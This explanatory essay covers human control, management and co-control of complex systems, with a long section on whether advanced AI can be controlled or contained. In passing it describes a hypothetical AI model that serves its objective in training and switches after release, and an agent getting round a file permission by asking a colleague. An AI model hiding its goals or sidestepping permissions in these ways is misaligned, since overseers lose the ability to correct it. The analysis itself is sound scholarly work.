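# Human control, management and co-control of complex, partly self-directed systems

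## What full control, management and co-control mean

Human control of a partly self-directed system is the influence people have over it. The behaviour of such a system depends on its own internal rules, learning or goals as well as on people's instructions. Examples include ecosystems, economies, automated aircraft and AI agents, which are AI systems that can use tools to take actions such as running code or sending messages. Many of these systems are also complex, meaning they have many interacting parts whose joint behaviour nobody can work out by examining each part separately.

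The word "control" does not suit partly self-directed systems well, because it suggests either that a person commands the system or that nobody does. The writer Kevin Kelly looked for better words in *Out of Control* (1994), a book about machines and organisations that behave like living things. He considered full control, management and an arrangement he named "co-control".

### Kelly's search for a word

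Kelly's chapter on the future of control opens with Mickey Mouse. In *Steamboat Willie*, Mickey's first film, Walt Disney had full control of the character, who did only what an animator had drawn. Kelly then imagines three graphic artists who, in the winter of 2001, rebuild Mickey as software. This Mickey can walk, leap and show surprise by himself, inside a simulated world with gravity and wind. The artists tell him only to enter a room and chase his hat. The simulation produces the stumble on the stairs, the bounce and the bunching carpet. At this stage Mickey still follows the script, and the animators have given up only the choice of individual movements.

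Next the artists add a learning module. Mickey remembers what he did in the takes that the director kept, and he does more of it. After five years of this he is hostile to Donald Duck, loses his temper when a mallet hits him, and balks when the director orders him off a cliff, because he has learned to avoid edges. The studio could presumably still switch Mickey off, but the programmers can no longer code around these habits without upsetting the skills they want to keep. They compare the problem to an ecology, or to a personality.

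Kelly concludes that control is a spectrum from total domination to "out of control", and that the varieties in between have no names. He concedes that even "out of control" is an exaggeration, since makers keep an indirect influence over what they have made. Parents, for instance, control a child directly through obedience, but have more control indirectly, through upbringing.

Kelly then considers several words for the middle of the spectrum. A shepherd lacks complete authority over the flock but still has some control. A grower "husbands" plants by helping them towards their natural ends or deflecting them slightly. Kelly finds the word "manage" to be "close, but not perfect". A woman can manage a difficult child, a barking dog or a sales department of 300. But people also speak of managing the Everglades, where they have little influence over what the snakes and marsh grass do, and of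 managing a national economy that operates independently. They manage a telephone network without supervising how any particular call is connected. Kelly argues that in these last three cases the word implies more oversight than anyone has.

The telephone network seems the weakest of Kelly's examples. Its operators want calls to connect, and they can mostly ensure that without following any individual call, so their ignorance of the details matters little. In the economy, the people who are supposed to manage it can't control even the result. Kelly does not distinguish this much more serious failing from the first.

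Kelly settles on the term "co-control", which he takes from the cockpit. Engineers first had pilots watch the autopilot, which people do badly because they get bored. The Airbus A320 reversed the roles by having a computer limit what the pilot can command. Kelly expected pilot and computer to end up in a "constant tussle". He saw the same relation between a cowboy and a horse, and between an actor and a digital cat driven by the actor's facial movements, where the cat "pushes back" and helps the actor to be a better actor.

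It makes more sense to treat co-control as a different arrangement from management than as a better name for it. If "manage" overstates what a park authority can do in the Everglades, as Kelly suggests, "co-control" overstates it further. The term implies shared decisions, as when a pilot and a flight computer both act on the same turn at the same moment, and a park authority does not share decisions with marsh plants. The terms also overlap in Kelly's own usage, since he writes that the pilot will "manage, or shepherd" the computer under co-control.

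An earlier chapter gives a separate reason why control runs out. Kelly describes "swarm systems", such as bee colonies and markets, in which many members each react to internal rules and local conditions. Four features mark them:

- no imposed central control
- autonomous subunits
- dense connections between the subunits
- causes that run among peers in a web instead of down a chain

Kelly calls such systems "noncontrollable" because there is no one in charge for an outsider to give orders to. An outsider has to influence them at leverage points, by turning the members' own tendencies to a new purpose, as a shepherd uses sheep's fear of wolves. Kelly lists unpredictability and obscurity as separate drawbacks, but they also affect control. When A affects B and B affects A, the cause of an event spreads through the web until nobody can find the trigger, and a person who cannot trace causes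 has trouble choosing the input to produce a given result.

"Noncontrollable" is too strong a word for what Kelly's argument supports. A shepherd who gets the flock into the pen has some control over it. Kelly's reasons rule out command over each member and make precise steering doubtful, but they allow the loose influence that he spends chapter 16 trying to name.

The swarm and the mouse are also hard to control for different reasons and need different remedies, though Kelly describes both as lost control. Mickey has learned aims that conflict with an order, so his director needs some way to prevail when they disagree. A market can be hard to control even without aims of its own, because its members are too numerous and too entangled for a finance minister to know what each intervention will do.

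Kelly revisits the book in *Still Out of Control* (2021), an essay on his website, The Technium, that he updated in May 2026. His biggest regret is the title. He now writes that the book is less about losing control than about "a new kind of para-control", along with decentralised power and emergence. In an earlier version of the essay, he answers the question of what he would change by saying he found only typos, so the regret is probably recent. He stands by the book's principles and calls neural networks, the learning programs behind current AI, a prime example of the bottom-up systems he described. He does not define para-control or mention co-control. He also concedes that nobody has a working measure of complexity.

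### Working definitions

Full control, one of Kelly's terms, means here that the human, or limits the human set in advance, can bring the system to any state the human wants within its normal range and keep it there. Nobody has to do the work by hand. A good thermostat gives a householder full control of the room's temperature, within what the boiler can deliver, even though the householder never touches the boiler.

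Under management, the human sets goals, limits, resources and incentives and makes corrections based on results, while the system chooses its own actions. Kelly's shepherding and husbandry are forms of management. Under co-control, the human and the system both shape the same action or decision, and each can limit or resist the other.

Four questions distinguish full control, management and co-control. The third is who has authority, meaning both the right and the technical power to decide what happens when the human and the system disagree.

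| | Full control | Management | Co-control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The human | The human, though the system's own tendencies restrict which goals are realistic | Usually the human, though the system can resist or redirect the pursuit of it |
| Who picks each action? | The human, directly or through limits fixed in advance | The system | Both, on the same action |
| Who prevails in a disagreement? | The human | The system at the moment of acting; the human afterwards, by changing goals, limits or resources | Whichever side the design favours for that kind of disagreement |
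| What must the human know? | The state of the system and the effect of each input | Which results matter, how to measure them and which levers move them | What the system is doing now, and why it resists, in time to respond |

An invented case shows how the columns differ. A team of programmers keeps its code in a shared repository, which stores the files and a record of every change, and assigns an AI agent to tidy it. One file is an old script that no other file uses, but a colleague in accounts runs it by hand once a quarter.

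Under full control, a programmer writes out every deletion and renaming, and the agent's permissions allow nothing else. If the script is on the list, the agent deletes it as ordered, and the mistake comes from what the programmer did not know. The control is full partly because the programmer can restore the file from the record. It extends only to the agent, since the rest of the team keeps editing the repository in the meantime.

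Under management, the programmer asks the agent to remove unused code, keep the automated tests passing and stay out of the payments folder. The agent classes the script as unused and deletes it, and the tests still pass. When the accounts department complains at the end of the quarter, the programmer restores the file and tells the agent to leave alone anything a person has run in the past year. This new limit comes too late for this quarter's figures but applies to every later deletion.

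Under co-control, the programmer and the agent work through the files together. The programmer marks the script for deletion. The agent finds in the logs that somebody ran it in July, and holds the deletion until the programmer has dealt with the objection. The agent could just as easily propose the deletion and the programmer, who remembers accounts, block it. The team must have settled beforehand who prevails if the two still disagree. Co-control alone does not save the script, because one of them has to learn the fact about accounts before the file is deleted.

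### In the loop and on the loop

Most writing on automation uses a different vocabulary, which describes a person's position relative to the loop, the repeated cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces this vocabulary to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which divided control systems into those with "a human in the loop" and those without. In 2012 Human Rights Watch defined three positions for robotic weapons. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and delivers force while an operator oversees it and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it does both without any human input.

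*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human in the loop from a human on the loop by causal role instead of spatial position. A person is in the loop if the process produces no decision without their contribution, and on the loop if it produces decisions by default but they can prevent or change them. In the repository, a programmer is in the loop if nothing merges until they approve it, and on the loop if each deletion takes effect after ten minutes unless they object.

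Neither position determines how much influence the person has. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) cite a United States delegation's point that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every strike the weapon recommends exercises little, if any, judgment. Such an operator is still fully in the loop. DiNapoli gives the example of the C-RAM, an American gun in service that detects and shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. A human authorises each engagement, but a former operator said that the time available is close to the limits of human reaction. The ability to override a weapon can also give a person little influence. Firlej and Taeihagh compare a weapon that nobody can override once it has begun selecting targets with one that can be overridden only for a very short time, and ask whether a human really controls the second.

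A person can also influence what a system does without taking part in each action. Baum and Laux describe an "anticipatory" form of involvement, in which a person sets the boundaries of permissible action before the system runs, then inspects what happens and revises the boundaries. The person who wrote an agent's permissions may be asleep when it deletes a file and still have determined more of the outcome than a colleague who approved 200 changes without reading them. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law holds that "meaningful human control", a standard from the debate on autonomous weapons, always referred to processes and rules that humans create and govern, and never required physical control of each weapon.

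Whether a person is in the loop or on the loop depends on which tasks count as part of the process. In DiNapoli's example, a driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process includes steering and switching the device on, but on the loop if it includes only keeping speed and distance. Recent papers also differ on who makes the decisions when a human is "in the loop". *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) uses "human-in-the-loop" for arrangements in which the human keeps the main decision-making authority. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses it for those in which the AI drives decisions and humans intervene selectively, and reserves "AI-in-the-loop" for those in which the human decides.

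DiNapoli would have the US Department of Defense stop using the "loop" phrases. That seems unnecessary, because there is a real difference between a gate and a switch. If the programmer goes to lunch, the gate stops the agent, while the switch lets it continue. Baum and Laux accept that their classification depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process, and that a person in the right position also needs the capacity, information and authority to use it. The phrases therefore remain useful if a writer names the decision in question and does not treat a person's position as evidence of influence.

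### Shneiderman's objection to a single spectrum

Engineering has a scale similar to Kelly's spectrum, the ten levels of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects that this scale, like the carmakers' levels of self-driving, assumes that every increase in automation reduces human control. He thinks this trade-off is unnecessary.

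He instead draws two axes, one for automation and one for human control, which gives four kinds of device. A mousetrap is low on both. A piano has high human control and almost no automation, and an airbag is the reverse because nobody could intervene in time. He argues that elevators and phone cameras are high on both.

His most developed example is pain relief after surgery. A drip bag that delivers a fixed amount of morphine has little automation and gives the patient little control. A machine that sets doses from body sensor readings adds automation but no patient control. A trigger that the patient squeezes adds control with little automation, and needs a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses to prevent an overdose. The design Shneiderman prefers keeps the trigger, uses sensors and machine learning to set safe doses, explains the limits to the patient, and has a hospital centre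 monitor hundreds of the devices.

This argument is persuasive about outcomes. The patient with the best pump gets more of what they want, more safely, while the machine does more of the work. But "human control" changes meaning along Shneiderman's axis. The pianist controls every action, while the camera user controls the picture. For any single choice, the old trade-off still holds. Either the camera or the photographer sets the focus, and the photographer can take that choice back by tapping the screen. High automation and high control can coexist because a task contains many choices, and a good design leaves people the ones they care about.

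In *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, Shneiderman (2022) recommends setting the degree of control task by task. He also points out that control happens over different time frames. In an airliner, automatic systems run the engines over milliseconds, pilots fly over minutes, ground controllers and airline managers revise plans over hours, and managers schedule maintenance over weeks.

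No one has measured where devices fall on Shneiderman's chart. He places them by judgment and lists objective measures of control and autonomy as future work. Later writers have still adopted the chart, sometimes applying it more strictly. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) keeps his point that too much automation and too much human control are separate dangers. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats high autonomy with low human control as a fault in itself, although Shneiderman put airbags and pacemakers in that category and thought them acceptable after extensive testing. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* still describes human control of AI as a single spectrum from full human control to full AI autonomy.

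Given the objection, Kelly's spectrum can't be treated as a line on which the person loses control as the system gains it. His own remark about parents had already undermined that idea. Obedience and upbringing are two kinds of influence that can vary separately. For example, a well-trained dog may need few orders, and an untrained one can still be kept on a short lead.

Kelly's three notions still apply, as kinds of arrangement that can exist side by side in one system. The programmers in the example could keep full control of the payments folder, manage the agent's work on everything else, and share decisions about deletions with it. Shneiderman insists that computers are not teammates, collaborators or partners, which is an objection to Kelly's talk of "partnership" but not to co-control. Co-control as defined above requires only that each side can limit the other, and Shneiderman approves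 of that mechanism elsewhere. He praises the interlock that keeps a pilot from engaging reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground.

Shneiderman also doesn't answer Kelly's hardest case. He says that complex, poorly understood tasks most need high automation together with high human control, and he places them at the frontier of research. His examples of success are elevators, cameras and household appliances, whose makers understand them well. None of them has picked up habits that its engineers must work around, as the imagined Mickey had, so their success is weak evidence that people could have the same control over a system that has.

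## What full control requires and when it is impossible

Under the demanding definition that the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave in *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will, A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. Full control, as defined above, also requires that A can keep B in that state, and it allows A to drive B through limits fixed in advance.

The words "normal states" keep the definition reasonable, since a driver controls a car without being able to make it fly. But they also leave a loophole, because anyone can claim control of a system by counting as normal only the states they can produce.

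The word "whichever" in Dennett's definition matters just as much. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) defines control more loosely, saying that A controls B if A can influence B so as to achieve the states A desires. By that definition, a person who wants a door open and wedges it with a doorstop controls the door. By Dennett's, the person controls it only if they could also have had it shut. Principia Cybernetica Web's dictionary entry *CONTROL* includes an even looser definition from Klaus Krippendorff, in which any one-way communication involves control of the receiver by the sender, so a weather forecaster would control everyone who hears the forecast.

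Control also takes more than causing something to happen. Dennett (2019) illustrates the difference with ballistic trajectories and remote control. A gunner causes a shell to land where it does but can't correct its path after firing. The pilot of a remote-controlled plane can correct its path, as long as signals come back about where the plane is and go out to its rudder, a circuit engineers call a feedback loop.

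### The feedback loop and its delay

A household thermostat has all the parts of the loop. The householder sets a target, say 20 degrees, and a sensor measures the room's temperature. The thermostat subtracts the measurement from the target to get the error. If the room is at 18 degrees, the error is 2 degrees and the thermostat switches the boiler on. The boiler warms the room, and the cycle repeats until the error disappears. Nobody has to predict the weather or know that someone left a window open, because the sensor detects the drop in temperature whatever its cause.

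In practice the target is a range. *Top-Down Causation by Information Control* (2007) describes a comparator, which compares the outcome with the goal and stops sending error signals once the outcome is within a tolerated range.

Every loop also has a delay. Suppose a room warms by 0.1 degrees a minute when the radiators are hot and cools at the same rate when they are cold, and the radiators respond ten minutes after the thermostat switches. When the room reaches 20 degrees, the thermostat turns the boiler off, but the room keeps warming for ten minutes and reaches 21. When it cools back to 20, the boiler starts, but the room falls to 19 before the radiators are hot. The temperature swings between 19 and 21 indefinitely. If the delay is twenty minutes, it swings between 18 and 22, even with the same sensor and boiler.

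Forceful correction can make the swings worse. Suppose a shower is 4 degrees too hot, and each time the person adjusts it, they correct for the full error from one adjustment earlier. The errors are then 4, 4, 0, −4, −4, 0, 4, 4 and so on indefinitely. If the person corrects by half as much, the errors are 4, 4, 2, 0, −1, −1, −0.5, 0 and soon fade. Delay therefore limits how strongly a controller can act as well as how soon, and a person in the loop adds their own reaction time to that delay.

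The householder sets the thermostat's target. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024) treats the source of a system's goals as the crucial difference between control systems and agents. Designers or evolution fix a control system's goals, while an agent generates its own to some degree. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make goal-setting part of control. They define being in control as being able to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, provided the goals are not a foregone conclusion. For example, people don't control the sunrise even though it reliably happens as they wish, because it would happen anyway.

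Chin and colleagues also require the goals of a system's parts to agree well enough with the goal of the whole. A boiler has no goals that could conflict with the householder's, so the classical mathematics of control can omit this requirement. The imagined Mickey, who balked at the cliff, would not meet the requirement.

### Reaching a state and staying there

A thermostat connected only to a boiler gives the householder no control over a room's temperature on a hot day, even if it measures and compares perfectly, because a boiler can't cool a room. Engineers call a system controllable if some choice of inputs can take it from any state to any other. Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman developed a test of controllability for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes and add up.

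In such a system the state changes at the rate x′ = Ax + Bu, where x lists the n quantities that describe the system and u is the input. The matrix A records how the quantities affect one another, and B records which of them the input affects directly. Kalman's test places the matrices B, AB, A²B and so on, up to Aⁿ⁻¹B, side by side. The system is controllable exactly when the combined matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its columns point in independent directions. The columns of B give the directions in which the input pushes the state directly, and those of the later matrices give the directions in which the system passes that push on.

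Take a system with two quantities and one input:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂

x₂′ = x₂ + u

The input acts directly only on x₂, so B is the column (0, 1). Multiplying it by A gives AB = (1, 1). The two columns point in different directions, so the rank is 2 and the operator can control both variables, moving x₁ through x₂.

Now let the input enter the equation for x₁ instead:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + u

x₂′ = x₂

B and AB are now both (1, 0), so the rank is 1 and the system fails the rank test. The equation for x₂ contains neither u nor x₁. Unless x₂ starts at exactly zero, it grows by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time, whatever the operator does.

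The operator of this uncontrollable system can still hold x₁ steady by choosing u to cancel x₁ + x₂, but u then has to grow along with x₂. Similarly, a parent might keep a child's bank balance level with ever larger transfers while the child's debts compound. Anyone who looked only at the balance would think the situation was under control. Brcic and Yampolskiy distinguish control of a system's output from control of its inner state, and here the operator controls only the output.

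Even a system that passes the test may not be under full control. The controllable system can reach any state, but it can rest only where x₂ = −x₁, because x₁ keeps changing everywhere else. An operator can bring it to (1, 1) but not keep it there. The test also ignores limits on the input. If u must stay between −1 and 1 and a disturbance pushes x₂ above 1, then x₂ + u is positive whatever the operator chooses, so x₂ keeps growing and the operator can't bring it back. The operator also needs to know A and B to apply the test, and few people who deal with an economy or an ecosystem could write down even approximate versions of them.

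### Knowing the state

The operator has to know the system's state to choose the right input. A system is observable if a record of its inputs and outputs is enough to work out its internal state. This doesn't always require a sensor for every quantity. In the controllable system, an operator who measures only x₁ can work out x₂ from how fast x₁ is changing. But measuring only x₂ can never reveal x₁. Since x₁ has no effect on x₂, the same readings fit every possible value of x₁.

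Brcic and Yampolskiy write that controlling a system's state is impossible without observability. That is true in practice for an operator who doesn't already know the state, but in Kalman's theory controllability and observability are separate properties. The controllable system with a sensor on x₂ alone is not observable. Inputs exist that would bring x₁ to its target, but the operator can't tell which ones they are.

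Chin and colleagues list more ordinary ways for sensing to fail, including distorted readings, measurements that are too coarse and indicators that lag behind events. Better instruments may fix these problems, but they can't help when different internal states produce the same data, because no amount of that data can distinguish the states.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a theoretical possibility in which a large AI model serves the desired objective throughout training and switches to another after release. Until the switch, its outputs could match those of a model that will never switch. An observer would have to find the difference inside the model or create conditions that trigger the switch early.

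### Having enough responses

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, was a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He asked how many different responses a controller needs. He used "variety" to mean the number of distinguishable states or responses that something has. According to his law of requisite variety, a controller's variety limits how far it can reduce the variety of outcomes.

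Suppose an operator has eight buttons and faces 64 kinds of fault. A table of outcomes has a row for each fault and a column for each button, and each cell shows what happens if the operator presses that button when that fault occurs. In this example, no outcome appears twice in the same column, so pressing the same button for two different faults always leads to different outcomes.

The operator must pick one cell in each of the 64 rows. Because there are only eight columns, at least eight of the picks must fall in the same column, where all the outcomes differ. Even perfect choices therefore leave at least 64 / 8 = 8 different outcomes. In bits, which count doublings, 64 faults are 6 bits and eight buttons are 3, so at least 6 − 3 = 3 bits of variety remain in the outcomes.

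The result depends on the assumption about columns. Without it, one response can deal with many disturbances. For example, thick insulation keeps a room comfortable by holding the temperature inside nearly constant in very different weather. Eight outcomes may also be good enough if the operator can accept all eight.

The calculation also assumes that the operator recognises each fault. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the proof of Ashby's law assumes perfect information and infinite speed. If the operator's panel can show only four different warnings, with one chosen button for each, at least 16 outcomes remain and four of the buttons go unused. Extra controls are of little use to an operator who has poor information about the system.

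Chin and colleagues apply the idea to organisations and societies, where a controller can lack variety even when it has many possible actions. It may lack force, or be unable to reach the place where the trouble starts. The people in charge may regard some responses as unacceptable and never consider them. Many small disturbances may also arrive together and overwhelm a controller that could have handled any one of them. For example, if courts are swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, judges can lose control of their caseload without any AI system gaining control of the court.

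An operator with too few responses for the disturbances a system faces can add responses or reduce the kinds of disturbance. If the 64 kinds of fault are cut to eight, Ashby's law no longer rules out holding the system to a single outcome. Much of engineering reduces disturbances by enclosing a machine so that few things can happen to it.

### Whether a controller needs a model

The operator who knows which button suits which fault seems to have a model of the system. A 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ashby is titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", but its theorem is narrower. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), the theorem covers regulators that minimise the entropy of the outcome, a measure of its unpredictability. Any of these regulators that is as simple as possible must be a "homomorphic image" of the system.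 Roughly, each state of the system determines one response, so the regulator behaves like a coarser copy of the system.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that this theorem doesn't cover every good regulator, because some are more complicated than they need to be. A regulator that tossed a coin between two equally effective responses would do as well as one that always chose the same response, but the theorem would not apply to it. Brcic and Yampolskiy add that a regulator can be good enough without being optimal.

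"Good" and "model" also have weaker meanings in the theorem than in ordinary speech. A heating system that keeps a house at exactly 5 degrees would count as good because its outcome is very predictable. A regulator that gives the same response in every state counts as a model of the system, though an extremely coarse one.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a fix in a 2021 blog post. His regulator receives only some data about the system's state, and it has to condense them into a memory before it is given a goal. If the possible goals are varied enough, the memory has to keep all the information in the data about how likely each state is. Such a memory is much closer to what people usually mean by a model.

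Virgo and colleagues offer a different repair. They describe a controller and its environment as two machines that exchange actions and sensor readings. An observer chooses a "good set" of joint states, such as all those in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The controller is a good regulator if the good set contains some group of joint states that the pair never leaves once inside. The observer can then treat each controller state as a belief about the environment. For example, a thermostat's "heating" state can be treated as the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with "heating" in that group.

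Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs assigned in this way stay consistent as new readings arrive. Every good regulator can therefore be interpreted as having a model, but the model depends partly on the observer and may be trivial. A doorstop, for example, has only one state, so an observer can assign it only one belief, which never changes. Conant and Ashby had concluded that the only sensible way to design a regulator is to build a model first, but Virgo and colleagues think their own theorem doesn't support that advice.

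Wentworth's repair is more relevant to full control. A doorstop needs no knowledge because it serves one goal, but Dennett's controller must be able to put the system into whichever normal state the controller wants, and what it wants may change. Serving so many possible goals requires knowing a good deal about the system. The user doesn't need to have this knowledge, though. A householder who turns the thermostat dial from 20 to 17 relies on what the engineers knew about boilers.

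### Limits fixed in advance

For this reason, full control doesn't require anyone to be watching. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that control needs either real-time human judgment or a prior definition of what the system may do. Their example is fuel injector pumps, which operate too quickly for human oversight. In a four-stroke engine turning 3,000 times a minute, each cylinder needs fuel 25 times a second, and no driver could approve each dose. Engineers therefore set in advance how the dose will depend on readings such as engine speed and airflow, along with its minimum and maximum.

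The engineers can do this because they know the engine well and the injector has only one task. They can list the conditions it will meet and test its response to each. Manheim and Homewood say that limits of this kind are enough without human oversight only if designers have formalised all the relevant systems and scenarios. They think such controls are impossible to design if the context changes or if nothing bounds what the system may do. When a driver fills a petrol car with diesel, the injector still calculates a dose, but its rule doesn't cover that fuel. *Human-controllable AI* calls this a "rule blind zone", in which the machine has to rely on human judgement. People who tried to keep forests and rivers in one fixed state met the same difficulty on a far larger scale.

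Manheim and Homewood also count the training that discourages a language model from giving unacceptable answers, and the standing instructions an operator gives it, as controls that people impose in advance. They are right about the timing, but unlike with the injector, nobody has formalised the situations a general-purpose assistant may meet, so nobody can check that the training covers them. Users may also be able to undo the training by training the model further, which Manheim and Homewood regard as circumventing the control.

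File permissions are more like the injector. In the example of the shared repository, the permission that keeps the agent out of the payments folder is a small, known program with one job. It blocks every attempt by the agent to change the folder, whatever led to the attempt. The programmers can therefore control what the agent does directly to those files without having to predict its behavior. However, if the agent can send messages, it could still get around the permission by asking a colleague to make the change.

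The Safeguarded AI research programme aims to replace such piecemeal limits with reliable models of the world that would let people prove claims about an AI system's behaviour. Manheim and Homewood cite it as a possible solution that is not yet available.

### Whether advanced AI is uncontrollable in principle

Some computer scientists have argued that the difficulty is permanent and mathematical. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) presents the best-known version of this argument, which rests on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run for ever.

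No checker can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. Suppose one could. For any program T and input I, we could write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful. The new program would harm people exactly when T stops. We could therefore use the checker to determine, for every T and I, whether T stops, which Turing proved impossible.

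Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds. They assume that such a machine could simulate any program on any input and could take at least one harmful action. They call the machine containable only if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Deciding when to stop it would require the perfect checker, so they conclude that nobody can contain it.

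The proof that no perfect checker exists is sound, but it doesn't depend on the machine's intelligence. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory could also simulate any program, so nobody can build a perfect harm checker for laptops either. Alfonseca and colleagues accept something close to this. They note that people run billions of programs without proof that opening a phone app won't start a nuclear war, and are rightly confident for practical purposes that it won't. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable, but it is based on what such a machine might be able to do, not on computability theory.

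Their conclusion also depends on requiring the strategy to let every harmless action through. A cautious checker could allow only the programs it had proved harmless. It would block some harmless programs and so fail the definition of containment, but the proof does not show that it is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues object that complete isolation, the extreme case of caution, would forgo the machine's benefits, but there are many possible designs between total isolation and a perfect filter.

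The argument also concerns prediction before a program runs, which is only one way to control something. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Turing's result, together with Kurt Gödel's theorems about the limits of proof, to argue that sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. But a thermostat can keep a house warm without predicting the weather, because it corrects errors as they appear. This kind of control fails when the first error is irreversible or correction comes too late. Both are serious possibilities with a very capable machine, but they don't follow from the undecidability of the halting problem.

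Brcic and Yampolskiy make a broader case by surveying dozens of impossibility results, including those of Ashby, Conant and Turing. Manheim and Homewood cite the survey for the view that robust control of AI is fundamentally impossible, but the survey itself is more guarded. It lists the result of Alfonseca and colleagues as proven, but describes Yampolskiy's own result on the uncontrollability of AI as proven "under degenerate conditions". This is presumably because his argument relies on ordering a machine to disobey, an order it can neither follow nor break without contradiction. The survey lists the claim that people can't reliably interrupt an AI system as unproven. It concludes that the results from logic rule out a 100% guarantee of security, which engineers don't have for a bridge either.

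Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey points out that control does not ensure safety, since people often make unsafe choices. It repeats Yampolskiy's distinction between four kinds of control. Under explicit control, the machine takes an order literally. Under implicit control, it applies some common sense. Under aligned control, it works out what the person meant. Under delegated control, it decides what would be best for the person in the long run. Explicit control is closest to full control, but it doesn't protect the person from a badly worded order. Delegated control might protect the person from their own mistakes, but it gives them no say in what the machine does.

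The most direct reply to the halting argument is that designers don't have to accept arbitrary programs. Melo and colleagues agree that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system will always satisfy some standard. They propose starting from components with a proven property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations, so it always stops. If its input is L bits long, someone could in principle check all 2ᴸ inputs, but for a page of 2,000 characters at 8 bits each, that number has more than 4,800 digits.

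Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a less demanding design, in which a second program checks each output before release and replaces any output it rejects with an acceptable default. Everything the combined system releases passes the check, whatever the network inside it does. Agents complicate the design because they run in a loop, with each output leading to another input, and the loop may never end. A counter that stops the agent after a set number of steps restores the guarantee that it halts. But a program that checks one output at a time could still approve every step of a harmful sequence.

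Melo and colleagues gave the published version a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). "Resolve" is too strong, since they acknowledge in the earlier version that a machine that always stops may still be misaligned, and that designers could use the same method to make one that is provably misaligned. They also identify the judge as the main practical difficulty. For a classifier that states the probability that a picture shows a cat, the judge only needs to check that the answer lies between 0 and 1. Nobody knows how to write an equally reliable judge for an agent that answers a company's email.

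Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the proposal to restrict programs. They argue that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, works only for highly restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling. A superintelligence would use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input. They think restricting it enough for verification would make it useless against epidemics, poverty and climate change, the problems people would build it to solve.

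The programming language is a weak reason, because engineers do verify particular programs in general-purpose languages. A problem that is undecidable in general can still be solved in particular cases. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss "busy beavers", the programs that write the most symbols before stopping among all programs of their size. When they wrote, the champion with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other machines had resisted analysis. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the remaining cases and proved that none of them beats the champion. But the difficulty grows quickly. With one more state, the record holder in 2016 ran for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

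Our limited ability to model the world is a much better reason than the halting problem to doubt that an agent can be fully controlled. Whether an agent's email does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, and nobody has a model of that good enough to support a proof. This would be just as much of an obstacle if the halting problem had a solution.

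## How management works in ecosystems and economies

Nobody has a complete model of a forest or a national economy, but people still have to manage both. For much of the twentieth century, foresters and water engineers coped by holding one important quantity steady, such as the number of insects in a forest or the height of water behind a levee. In terms of Ashby's law, they reduced disturbances instead of adding responses. This often worked for years, but in several well-known cases the system then became harder to control than before the intervention.

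### The pathology of command and control

The ecologists Holling and Meffe (1996) named this pattern in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*. They define the pathology as a loss of resilience that follows when managers reduce the range of natural variation in a system. A resilient system can absorb a shock without becoming a different kind of system.

When an agency succeeds in stabilising the one variable people care about, the system's natural variation shrinks. People then build farms, pulp mills and suburbs that depend on the control continuing, and the owners demand more of it. The agency cuts research and monitoring and concentrates on controlling more efficiently, so it is less likely to notice that the ecosystem is changing. A shock that the agency can't hold back then does more damage than it would have done before the control began, because the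 ecosystem is more fragile and people have more to lose.

Holling had studied one such case since the 1970s. The spruce budworm is a caterpillar that strips the needles from fir and spruce trees in eastern North America. *A Case Study of Forest Ecosystem Pest Management* (Holling, Dantzig and colleagues, 1975) reports that it has broken out periodically for centuries and that a single outbreak can kill much of the mature softwood in the affected areas. The Canadian province of New Brunswick, which relied heavily on its forest industry, began a large insecticide programme in 1951.

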